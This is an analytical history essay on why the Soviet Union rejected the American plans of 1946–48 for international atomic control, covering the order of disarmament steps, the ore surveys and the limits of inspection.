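# Soviet objections that international atomic control would entrench American dominance

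## The American monopoly and the proposals of 1946

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 it proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous step toward making a bomb, in every country, and promised to destroy its own bombs once that authority was in place. The proposal became known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it at the United Nations. Soviet diplomats rejected it, arguing that it would preserve the American lead while appearing to end it, and they still held this position when the talks broke down in 1948.

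In this dispute the United States was the leading power, the state that already had a decisive technology, and the Soviet Union was the trailing power, the rival still trying to obtain it. Any agreement that stops both from going further leaves the trailing power behind. Whether the American terms made up for that disadvantage depends on their details, some of which changed between March and June 1946.

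### Why control starts with uranium

Atomic bombs are easy to hide, but the material inside them is much harder to make in secret. A bomb runs on a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits throws out neutrons that split others. Only a few materials, called fissile, can keep this up fast enough to explode, and in 1946 the two practical ones were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and the Americans had built enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate it. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, and the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made it from uranium. Producing either material therefore required mined uranium. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American expert study of March 1946, explained that thorium could not replace uranium, because it cannot sustain a chain reaction without uranium to start it. But a country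 that had smuggled out a fair amount of uranium could use it to turn thorium into explosive, so the experts wanted thorium controlled too, in case some uranium was diverted. Scientists advising the United Nations agreed, and the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1947) repeats their finding that the two metals "play a unique role".

A nuclear power station needs the same ore and refineries as a bomb, and much of the same plant. A country with a full civilian atomic industry has therefore done most of the work needed to make a bomb, and a treaty that banned only the finished weapon would leave that industry under national control. The American planners concluded that international control had to extend to the mines. Much of what the Soviet Union later called intrusive follows from that conclusion.

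### From the Moscow conference to the UNAEC

American officials did not expect the monopoly to last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada, the partners in the wartime bomb project, declared that they would share basic science with everyone but withhold industrial know-how until safeguards existed. Their stated reason, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, was that running an atomic industry required virtually the same knowledge as making weapons. The three governments asked the United Nations to set up a commission.

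The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took up the idea in Moscow that December. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda and then surprised James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, by accepting nearly everything. It insisted on one change, that the new commission answer to the Security Council "in matters affecting security". Each of the Council's five permanent members had a veto, the power to block any decision of substance, whereas the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members leaned towards Washington. The change therefore gave the Soviet Union a veto on these matters, part of which Baruch proposed to remove half a year later.

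The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946), passed by 47 votes to none. It asked the UNAEC for proposals on four matters:

- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy to the extent needed to keep its use peaceful;
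- the elimination of atomic weapons, and of other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against states that cheated.

The text does not set an order for them. The Soviet Union later insisted on starting with the third, while the United States insisted that the second and fourth be in place before the third took effect. The UNAEC's twelve members were the states on the Security Council and Canada.

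### The Atomic Development Authority

Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to draft the policy that the United States would bring to the new commission. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The central idea came largely from their physicist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The committee sent its report to Byrnes on 17 March 1946, and the State Department published it later that month.

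The consultants thought that a system in which nations kept their own mines and plants, with inspectors watching, would fail. They proposed taking the dangerous activities, meaning those that could lead to a bomb, away from nations and giving them to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority (ADA). The Acheson–Lilienthal Report defines these activities as everything to do with raw materials, the building and running of production plants, and research on atomic explosives. The ADA would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and continuously survey the world for new ones. It would run the mines, refineries and plants, and the United States would hand over Oak Ridge and Hanford.

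Nations would still conduct research other than on explosives and run power reactors of a safe type, under ADA licence and inspection. The ADA would supply the fuel for those reactors in "denatured" form, treated so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing does not work, though people at the time believed it did. An April 1946 statement on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report already conceded that no system could rely on denaturing alone.

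Two further features bear on the Soviet objection. The ADA would do research and build reactors itself, because the consultants argued that a staff that only policed other people's work would lack the knowledge to notice a new danger. It would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. This was the most attractive part of the design for a country behind in atomic development, since the Soviet Union could then take over any plant on its soil.

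The United States would hand over information, then plants and finally bombs to the ADA in stages, and would not stop its own atomic work before the ADA existed. The consultants left out penalties for cheating. According to the Department of Energy's history, they did this deliberately because they did not want terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu quotes them describing their work as "a place to begin" and not as a final plan.

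### What Baruch changed

President Truman picked Baruch to present the American case in March 1946. Baruch was seventy-five, rich and famous, and the Senate trusted him, which mattered because Congress was nervous about giving atomic secrets away. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a document that others had written and newspapers had already printed. The members of Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under him, partly to stay free to disagree in public. The plan Baruch presented at the opening session of the UNAEC on 14 June kept the ADA and its stages but changed other parts of the original.

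| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (June 1946) |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | No provision | Swift and certain penalties for listed violations, such as making or possessing a bomb |
| Veto | No change proposed | No veto in the Security Council over punishment for those violations |
| Mining and refining | The ADA owns and runs them | Private industry may carry them on, under ADA licence and inspection |
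| Survey of raw materials | A continuing task of the ADA | Required as a first step |

Accounts differ on how much Baruch changed the March text. The Department of Energy's history counts one major change, on enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe list all four and call the result more hawkish and friendlier to business. Their list is the better guide to the Soviet reaction because it includes the survey, which would have obliged the Soviet Union to disclose its ore deposits before the United States disclosed anything comparable. But the March text had already implied a survey, since it made control of the world's uranium and thorium the "first purpose" of the ADA, and controlling ore requires knowing where it is. The change on mining probably mattered least to Moscow, because the Soviet Union had no private mining companies to protect.

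Baruch told the UNAEC that he was offering a basis for discussion, but Wu observes that in practice the speech became a rather firm statement of the American position.

### Gromyko's answer and the vote of 30 December 1946

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June but hardly discussed the ADA. He proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with arrangements for control to follow, and he rejected any weakening of the veto. In July he told a UNAEC committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

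That same month Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu thinks the secrecy provisions may have made other governments doubt the American promise to give up the monopoly. The law also gave any future treaty precedence over its own terms, but a foreign reader would have noticed that Congress had kept the power to decide when safeguards were effective.

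When political negotiations stalled, the UNAEC asked its scientists whether control was technically possible. They reported in the autumn that they could find no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet member treated even this modest conclusion as "hypothetical and conditional", because the information behind it was "limited and incomplete". His objection had some merit. Most of the information came from two documents that the American government had chosen to publish, so the Soviet Union had to judge the plan on American data.

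Baruch forced a decision at the end of the year. On 30 December the UNAEC adopted its first report, which followed his proposals closely, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands.

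This vote took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), although several accounts, including Zaidi and Dafoe's, place it in the Security Council. The ten votes and two abstentions add up to twelve, but the Council had only eleven seats. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), also reported in a cable home that evening that the Commission had voted. The Council received the report afterwards and was still debating it on 14 February 1947, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14* (1947). The difference matters for judging Soviet conduct because an abstention in the UNAEC blocked nothing, and the Soviet Union could safely abstain there because it still had its veto in the Council.

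Gromyko's objections went beyond the veto over punishments. According to the Australian cable, he also wanted the control system placed squarely under the Security Council, and still wanted a decision on banning the bomb to come first. Kihss was therefore too hopeful, even on the day, in thinking the veto was "the only major item of divergence" left.

### Deadlock, and the end of the monopoly

Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote. In March 1947 the Security Council sent the report back to the UNAEC and asked for another. The UNAEC rejected twelve Soviet amendments and in September approved a second report with ten votes in favour, Poland abstaining and the Soviet Union now voting against. The scheme these majorities endorsed, a more detailed version of Baruch's, is called the majority plan. In a third report, in May 1948, the UNAEC admitted that the negotiators had reached an impasse.

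The Soviet Union used its veto only then, against a resolution that would have approved all three reports. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948) instead forwarded them to the General Assembly without endorsing them. It passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining. That autumn the Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The Assembly's resolution was not binding, and Wu judges that its value was mostly as propaganda.

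Both countries had continued their weapons work in the meantime. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at fewer than twenty bombs in 1947 and more than a hundred in 1949. Stalin had launched a crash programme in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The General Assembly suspended the UNAEC's work that November.

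### The Soviet charge

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko repeated the accusation to the UN Security Council in February 1947, and added that the aim was an illusion, because no country could hold such a monopoly indefinitely. The two statements are compatible, because a lead that would vanish within a few years if everyone kept working might last much longer under a treaty that stopped the others first. The Soviet charge had five parts. First, other countries would submit to control at once, while the United States would give up its bombs last, at a date nobody had set. Second, inspection would let foreigners map Soviet ore and enter Soviet territory, when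 the Americans had much less left to reveal. Third, international ownership would put the Soviet atomic industry, and decisions about its size, in the hands of a body that Moscow did not control. Fourth, majority rule would give control of that body to the United States and its friends, who had the votes. Fifth, punishment without a veto would let the same majority find the Soviet Union guilty and act on the finding, with no lawful way for Moscow to stop it.

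## The order of steps: why American bombs would go last

No American proposal set a date for the United States to give up its bombs, and the first proposal to set out stages put that step last. The order of the stages determined which country would be exposed, and for how long, if the process stopped partway.

### Bush's stages and the Moscow conference

Vannevar Bush sent his plan to Byrnes on 5 November 1945, ten days before the three wartime partners issued their declaration. In Zaidi and Dafoe's summary of the plan, the United Nations would first set up an agency to spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research. UN inspection would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants, with the most secret practical know-how shared last. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these steps.

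This left an awkward question, "what do we do with our bombs in the meantime". Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, took it up in a supplement to the plan, *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (1945). They tentatively suggested that the United States keep producing explosive material but announce that it would not assemble the material into bombs. It would store the material as bars for later use in power stations, and invite international inspectors to check the bars once a workable inspection system existed. They called this a "partial proof of our good will". The only drawback they saw was that the United States would need a period of preparation before it could use the material in bombs.

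The proposal was modest, since Moscow would have had to trust the American account of the bars until inspection began, and Bush and Groves did not mention the bombs already assembled. Still, it would have given the Soviet Union a concession early in the process, and it came from two men who took American security seriously. Baruch's speech seven months later included no similar concession.

Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, led the committee that turned Bush's plan into the draft Byrnes took to Moscow in December. They kept the stages but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. A dispute over one stage would then no longer have delayed all the later ones, which could have helped the Soviet Union but gave the United States less protection.

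The Moscow declaration and the resolution that created the UNAEC both repeated a formula from the November declaration, under which the commission would work "by separate stages" and the success of each stage would build confidence for the next. Wu reports that the Soviet side accepted this mainly in exchange for the link between the commission and the Security Council. Moscow had therefore agreed to stages in principle months before it saw the detailed American plans of 1946, but the formula was vaguer than those plans. It described the work of a commission that was to write proposals, and Baruch later cited it as the basis for a sequence in which countries would hand over ore, plants and weapons.

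### A section the consultants did not want to write

Lilienthal's consultants would have preferred to leave stages out. Wu recounts that their first draft said only that a survey of raw materials had to come first, because the ADA could not operate without one. Acheson's committee insisted on more, for reasons of American security. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Acheson wanted the first phase to serve as a test, and the process to stop there if it revealed bad faith. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union over other matters, any of which could wreck the scheme before it was finished. Groves asked for the most explicit stages possible, to show "where the American people would come out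 if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

The consultants anticipated the Soviet objection before any Soviet diplomat could read their report. They thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan, and they worried about giving it a "made-in-America stamp". They wrote the section anyway because they expected someone else would write it if they refused.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report separated the steps that the plan technically required from those on which governments could bargain. Control of raw materials had to come first, along with some other early tasks, such as setting up laboratories, planning boards and interim accounts of what the American plants produced. The remaining steps could follow in many different orders. They included the transfer or closure of Oak Ridge, Hanford, the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, the stocks of fissile material and the bombs themselves.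 The report said that the order of these later steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This is a large concession to the Soviet case, because it means that, by its designers' own account, the control system did not need the bombs to go last, and the reasons for putting them there were strategic.

The consultants also reassured American readers that Oak Ridge and Hanford would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so a breakdown at any point would leave the United States "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published that sentence, so Moscow could read it. The journalist I. F. Stone, writing in *The Nation* in April 1946, complained that the plan asked for "an immediate quid for a distant quo" and warned that the whole fight might be lost over the timing of the disclosures.

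Acheson's committee dealt with those disclosures in its covering letter, printed in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). It identified at least four points at which the United States would release information, beginning with whatever other governments needed to judge whether the proposals could work. This early information would be theoretical, and the consultants thought it might shorten a rival's effort by a year or so, or might make no significant difference. They could not tell which without knowing the rival's plans and how much it had already learned. Even with all the theory, they wrote, a rival would need many years to produce weapons, so the United States would begin with the information that was safest to release.

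The same letter, which Wu quotes at length, addressed bomb production. The plan required the United States to stop making bombs "at some stage", and the American government would decide when. It did not have to stop when it proposed the plan or when the ADA began operating.

Baruch narrowed the choice in June when he told the UNAEC that bomb production would stop, and the United States would dispose of its existing bombs, after an adequate control system was working effectively and punishments for violators were in place. He added that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed a guarantee against other terrible weapons, and perhaps against "war itself". Taken literally, that condition would have put off disarmament forever. He probably did not mean it so strictly, but a suspicious listener could not be sure.

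Baruch offered to yield control of atomic activities in stages, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was running. *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the American bomb programme, says the United States would have reduced its arsenal a little after each stage of control took effect, but Baruch's words do not support this.

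### What each side would hold if the process stopped

The American texts fixed how the sequence would begin and, after Baruch's speech, how it would end. The steps in between were open to negotiation, so the order below is a reconstruction. The transfer of plants in particular could have started earlier or later.

| Step | United States gives | Soviet Union gives | Position if the process then collapses |
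|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, before the ADA exists | Theoretical information needed to judge the plan | Nothing specific | The United States keeps its bombs, plants and know-how. The Soviet Union keeps its secrets and has learned some theory. |
| Survey and control of raw materials | Data on its own ore, and what it knows about raw materials | Data on its ore, and access for surveyors | The United States still has everything it needs to make bombs, and now knows where Soviet ore lies. The Soviet Union has no bombs and has lost a secret. |
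| Transfer of plants to the ADA, and new ADA plants elsewhere | Ownership of Oak Ridge and Hanford, and practical know-how | Ownership of any plants it has built | The United States has bombs and can seize the plants on its soil. The Soviet Union can seize any ADA plant already standing on its own. |
| End of bomb-making | Its bombs and weapons know-how | Nothing further | Neither side has bombs. Both can seize local plants, and the United States has far more people with experience. |

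Most of the Soviet objection rests on the second row. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process partway through and lose little. They add that the Soviet Union would reveal secrets without getting anything from the United States in return at that point. This is slightly too strong, because the consultants had required every member to share knowledge about raw materials, so the United States would have had to disclose its own ore data. But the Soviet data would have been more useful, because the United States had atomic bombs and long-range aircraft to use with a map of Soviet mines, while the Soviet Union in 1946 could do little with a map of American ones.

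The third row might have suited Moscow much better, since an ADA plant on Soviet soil would have given it something to fall back on. But a plant takes years to build, and no American text included a promise that one would stand in the Soviet Union before the United States was due to give up its bombs.

### Pravda's question and Wallace's two cards

On 22 June 1946, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that the Soviet press had quoted most of Gromyko's speech answering Baruch's plan but had not yet described the plan itself. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, then asked why the United States could go on producing bombs in the meantime. The question was fair, since Acheson had already conceded that nothing in the plan required production to stop at the outset. In July, while the UNAEC was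 meeting, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific.

Gromyko was still making this objection in February 1947. According to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he complained that the American proposals postponed a ban "for an indefinite period of time", because the ban had to wait for a broad system of control. Such a system would take time to work out even if everything went fairly smoothly.

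Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce and a former Vice-President, wrote to Truman about the drift towards war on 23 July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards in the atomic negotiations: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium supplies. The United States held bombs, working factories, bombers and bases. In his view, it was asking Moscow to show both cards at once, and would decide afterwards whether to go on with the game.

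Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, also asked how Americans would feel if the positions were reversed and only Russia had the bomb, along with bombers with a 10,000-mile range and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. He thought continued American bomb production must look to other countries like preparation for a war that Washington regarded as inevitable, or like an attempt to intimidate everyone else. He proposed a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", so that Moscow would know what it would receive and when.

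Wallace described the atomic bargaining accurately, but the Soviet Union had advantages outside it. In the same letter he warned that an American attack on Soviet cities would bring the "prompt occupation of all Continental Europe by the Red Army". That army, which also worried Bush, gave Moscow a strong bargaining advantage. The Soviet Union could also wait. *Wallace Again*, a press report of September 1946, describes Wallace urging an agreement even though Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons. Stalling was a reasonable choice with a bomb programme already under way, and a clearer timetable would have had to be attractive enough to compete with it.

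The letter did not change the American position on stages. In a private note of 17 September, held by the Truman Library (1946), Truman recorded that he had asked for Wallace's views and told his staff he had received "a great political document". He also recorded passing it to Byrnes. The Commerce Department published the letter when it seemed about to leak, and Truman asked Wallace to resign.

### The chance of reaching the last step

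A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the order of steps matters. Suppose the process has four stages, each with a 20 per cent chance of breaking down. The Soviet Union completes its disclosure of ore in the first stage, and the United States surrenders its bombs when the fourth is complete. The ore survey is completed in 80 per cent of cases, but all four stages succeed in only about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). So in about 39 per cent of cases, the Soviet Union has made its full disclosure and the United States still has its bombs. In many of the cases where the first stage fails, the surveyors will have learned a good deal before the breakdown.

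The supporters of stages would have disputed the constant 20 per cent. Their theory was that each success would build confidence, which would make later breakdowns less likely. A Soviet planner might have expected the opposite, since the American sacrifice grows with each stage and so does the temptation to stop. The effect of each assumption is easy to work out:

| Chance of breakdown in stages 1 to 4 | Survey complete | Bombs surrendered | Survey complete, bombs kept |
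|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 80% | 41% | 39% |
| Falling: 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 80% | 58% | 22% |
| Rising: 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% | 95% | 58% | 37% |

The chance of final disarmament is the same whether the risk falls or rises from stage to stage, because both cases multiply the same four numbers. But the Soviet Union is much worse off when the risk comes late, since by then it has nearly always made its concessions. Acheson's wish to use the early stages as a test made sense if bad faith would appear early and on the Soviet side, but it offered no protection against an American change of mind at the end.

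Reversing the order would shift the risk from the Soviet Union to the United States without reducing it. Suppose the United States destroys its bombs in the first stage and the control system is complete only after the fourth. With a constant risk of 20 per cent at each stage, the bombs are gone in 80 per cent of cases and full controls exist in 41 per cent. That leaves 39 per cent of cases in which the United States has disarmed but has no complete system for detecting whether the Soviet Union is building a bomb.

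The two risks differ in how easily each side could undo its step. Once the Soviet Union had revealed where its uranium was, it could not take the information back. A country that dismantles its bombs can build new ones if it has kept the plants and the fissile material, and in 1947 the Soviet delegates themselves agreed that the nuclear fuel from dismantled bombs should be kept. The United States could therefore have recovered from a broken agreement if it noticed the violation in time, which it might not have done without inspectors.

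Governments can choose at each stage whether to continue. This creates a commitment problem, in which a state promises to do something later that will no longer be in its interest when the time comes, and nobody can force it to keep its word. Each government wanted the other to go first but could not give it a good reason to. Under the American order, the United States would reach the last stage still holding its bombs, after the Soviet Union had made its concessions. Truman could promise to disarm, but a later president and Congress would have to do it, possibly during a crisis over Berlin. Under the Soviet order, Moscow would already have the ban it wanted when the time came to admit inspectors. Wu notes that the Soviet Union acknowledged that nothing could guarantee an agreement on control once prohibition had been agreed.

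Some measures could have reduced the problem without removing it. The two sides might have exchanged smaller concessions simultaneously, for example by matching part of the ore survey with a halt in bomb assembly of the kind Bush and Groves had sketched. An early ADA plant on Soviet territory would have given the Soviets something to keep if the Americans reneged. A treaty deadline would at least have made American delay a visible breach. The consultants did suggest that the ADA's charter might contain time limits, but in their examples certain steps would *not* happen until some number of years had passed, or until control of raw materials had reached a certain effectiveness. Such limits protect the leading power from moving too soon but don't give the trailing power the deadline it needed.

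### The American reply

American officials thought that a deadline for destroying their bombs would oblige them to disarm whether or not the controls worked. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. Baruch asked in a speech that October why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament". If the United States destroyed its bombs while another country hid a programme, the country that broke the treaty would gain an atomic monopoly and the United States would be defenceless.

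During the UNAEC's second year, the Soviet Union proposed an amendment calling for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The American representative replied on technical grounds that the real issue was control of the nuclear fuel, because taking a bomb apart leaves the dangerous material in existence. The Soviet representative insisted on discussing control and destruction together. The delegates then tried to settle the matter in a resolution but, Wu recounts, could not even agree on what "destruction" meant. The American was right about the physics. A pledge to destroy bombs means little if the owner keeps the fuel unmonitored, and this should have concerned Moscow as much as Washington.

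There was a sound case for keeping the last bombs until inspection worked, but it applies less easily to the rest of the American position. The United States could have kept its existing bombs as insurance and still stopped making more, or offered to stop when the ADA took control of the ore. It could also have listed the conditions that would count as adequate control. Bush had argued inside Acheson's committee for defining the stages clearly enough to make the plan acceptable, and the first American memorandum to the UNAEC said that the treaty should specify when and under what conditions countries would outlaw atomic weapons. The United States did not propose the time or the conditions in any memorandum.

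### A timetable that never appeared

The UNAEC did not supply them either. Its majority said that countries should eliminate their weapons at the stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards then working gave security to every participating state, which no one could measure. The first report recommended that the treaty contain a schedule "in an orderly and agreed sequence", and that the UNAEC decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. This was a real concession, because it formally took the decision out of American hands. But ten of the commission's twelve members had just voted for the American plan, so Moscow had little reason to expect an independent judgement.

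The third report, in May 1948, repeated the recommendation word for word. The majority admitted that more detail would be desirable but saw no useful purpose in working on it "until agreement on the basic principles of control has been reached". This reasoning was circular, since the Soviet Union did not accept the principles partly because it did not know when the United States would give up its bombs.

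The American stockpile grew during the negotiations. According to US government figures declassified decades later, it held 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Nine bombs did little to offset the Red Army, which helps explain why Washington did not want to stop production. But for Moscow, an open-ended transition could have meant facing a much larger arsenal. If the process had begun in the summer of 1946 and taken three years, with production continuing at its actual rate, the United States would have reached the final stage with nearly twenty times as many bombs as it had at the start. An early transfer of Oak Ridge and Hanford to the ADA would have slowed that growth, but the date of the transfer was also left for later negotiation.

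## Surveys and inspection: what the Soviet Union would have had to reveal

The survey of raw materials would have come early in the process, while the United States still had its bombs, so Soviet planners had to consider what it would reveal to foreigners. That depended on where the surveyors and inspectors could go and who would read their reports.

### What the inspectors could do

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that the Atomic Development Authority's geologists and mining engineers would need access to many countries, but expressed the hope that this access could be kept modest. Enough was known about the geology of uranium and thorium that the authority might limit its surveys from the start, and it could rule out more areas as it went along.

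The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that international ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If nations could lawfully mine uranium, inspectors would have to work out whether a mine's operators were secretly diverting some of the ore. If only the Atomic Development Authority could mine it, the existence of any other uranium mine would be a violation.

The UNAEC had to turn this into legal powers. In December 1946 the Mexican delegate proposed a clause under which no government could "obstruct the course of control or inspection", by veto or in any other way. The committee drafting the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) could not agree on it. Working groups then spent three months of 1947 on six detailed papers, which seven states supported in late August, according to the press report *Seven States Agree on Plan*. The entries under inspection in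 the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) give an outline of the powers in the second report, which followed in September:

| Power | Scope |
|---|---|
| Inspection of declared activities | Mines, plants and materials that governments reported or the agency licensed |
| Ground surveys | Areas known to contain ore, and areas not known to contain any |
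| Flights | Routine flights over known ore areas, spot surveys, and flights where the agency suspected secret activity |
| Searches for hidden activity | Private and restricted places, with a warrant or the nation's special consent |
| Military land | Not exempt |

The survey and inspection powers had limits, but together they would have let an international staff that followed the right procedure examine almost any part of a country. No great power had accepted anything similar in peacetime.

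### Targets, weakness and a closed society

Moscow's most straightforward objection was military. Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, told the General Assembly in 1948 that the majority plan would oblige the Soviet Union to show inspectors where its heavy industry and arms factories were, giving American commanders "a complete map of military objectives". He assumed that whatever UN inspectors saw would reach Washington. American analysts later took the worry seriously. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes a top secret 1963 paper, prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which identified military vulnerability as the main Soviet concern about inspection. Access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and make an American strike on Soviet forces more effective.

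Inspectors would also have seen how weak the country was. The war had wrecked much of the western Soviet Union, and Moscow relied on the reputation of the Red Army to offset the American bomb. A geologist on the way to a mine would notice the state of the railways, the factories and the garrisons. In 1951 the CIA studied what each side would learn from a verified count of armed forces and weapons. It expected inspectors to pick up "collateral" information on economic conditions, the quality of weapons, training and the upkeep of equipment. The agency thought the United States would gain more of this, because the Soviet Union hid so much more to begin with. But it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, where its own intelligence was poor. (By 1951 Soviet spies had in fact already obtained a great deal from the wartime bomb project.)

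Another Soviet objection was that inspection would threaten the government's hold on its own people, though delegates did not say this openly and spoke instead of sovereignty. Shils (1948), a sociologist who followed the talks closely, argued in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that Soviet leaders regarded the barrier against foreign observers as one of their most important defences. The American plan would have sent what he called "an army of foreign inspectors and factory managers" through it. The 1963 paper likewise gave as a secondary Soviet concern the presence on Soviet soil of a rival authority that the leadership did not control and that existed to restrict its actions. Both are outsiders' readings of Soviet motives and so are weaker evidence than a Soviet document, but they are plausible, since it is hard to imagine Stalin's police letting foreigners question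 workers in a closed town.

These worries would have needed different remedies. Destroying the American bombs would have removed much of the fear about targets, and economic recovery would have left less weakness to hide, but neither would have made a dictatorship more willing to accept foreigners moving freely around the country.

### Gromyko accepts strict inspection

Soviet statements on inspection shifted considerably in the first year. In July 1946 Gromyko told a UNAEC committee that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946). On 22 October another Soviet delegate, Alexandrov, said his country could easily take part in a world inventory of uranium and thorium because the state owned its minerals. Other delegates asked whether an international body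 would conduct the inventory. After some delay, Shils recounts, Gromyko answered that national control was sufficient. Each government would then have counted its own ore and reported the result, which would have protected Soviet secrets but given other countries no reason to believe the figures. Six days later Stalin told an interviewer that "a strong international control is needed".

Gromyko gave a fuller answer to the Security Council on 5 March 1947. In the speech, printed as *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council* (1947), he accepted strict international inspection as a necessary part of control but rejected "unlimited control", which he equated with interference in a country's economy and internal affairs. He cited a January statement by British atomic scientists, which proposed that inspectors should need something like a search warrant.

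A search warrant lets the police enter a particular place once they have given a judge some reason to suspect it. An atomic inspector with a similar document could enter a suspect building but could not search the whole country in the hope of finding something. The proposal came from scientists in a country that had voted for the American plan, so Gromyko could argue that people who wanted effective control also saw a need to limit the inspectors.

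The Soviet delegate was much less helpful when other delegates asked what the limits of inspection would be. Shils describes an exchange later that month about whether Soviet-style inspection would include a search for secret plants. The delegate said that the treaty would have to define the scope of inspection. Asked whether the inspectors would come from several countries, he said they would be "under international authority". He agreed to take a question in writing, but when it arrived four days later he ruled it out of order. Shils suspected that Moscow had sent no instructions. The Grey River Argus (1947) reported that in May Gromyko repeated that effective inspection did not require unlimited powers, because these were incompatible with the independence of states.

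The majority then adopted warrants itself. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's index lists them under the second report, of September 1947, but not under the first. By that autumn, both sides accepted in principle that an inspector should need permission for some searches, and the difficulty was who would give it. Washington would have had little reason to trust warrants issued by a Soviet official when Moscow had something to hide, which was the only case that mattered. Moscow would have seen a warrant from an international court or agency as one more decision by a body full of America's friends.

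### The plants nobody declares

The main American reply was that inspectors who visited only the plants a government had declared would not find the ones it had left out. Under the Soviet proposals of June 1947, inspectors would "normally" have visited only declared plants, with special investigations when suspicion arose. In September Gromyko listed what could raise suspicion: a government's own reports, a mismatch between its accounts and the nuclear fuel inspectors observed, or activity inspectors noticed themselves. Shils pointed out that inspectors who saw only declared plants would have little chance of noticing anything suspicious elsewhere.

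He did not think the accounts would help much either, because nobody could determine exactly how much material a plant should produce from a given input. If a refinery handled 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its operators could account for it to within 2 per cent, up to 10 tonnes could disappear each year without inspectors being able to distinguish the loss from ordinary error. A hidden mine that fed a hidden refinery would not appear in the accounts.

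Some American scientists hoped to avoid the problem with a moratorium on large atomic plants, even peaceful ones, which would leave no lawful fuel to divert. But Shils argued that an international staff would still have to fly freely over every country and watch its mines. If governments refused that, inspectors would have to roam through their factories. The Soviet Union could therefore have reduced intrusion into its factories by accepting more at its mines, but it ruled this out by refusing an international ore survey.

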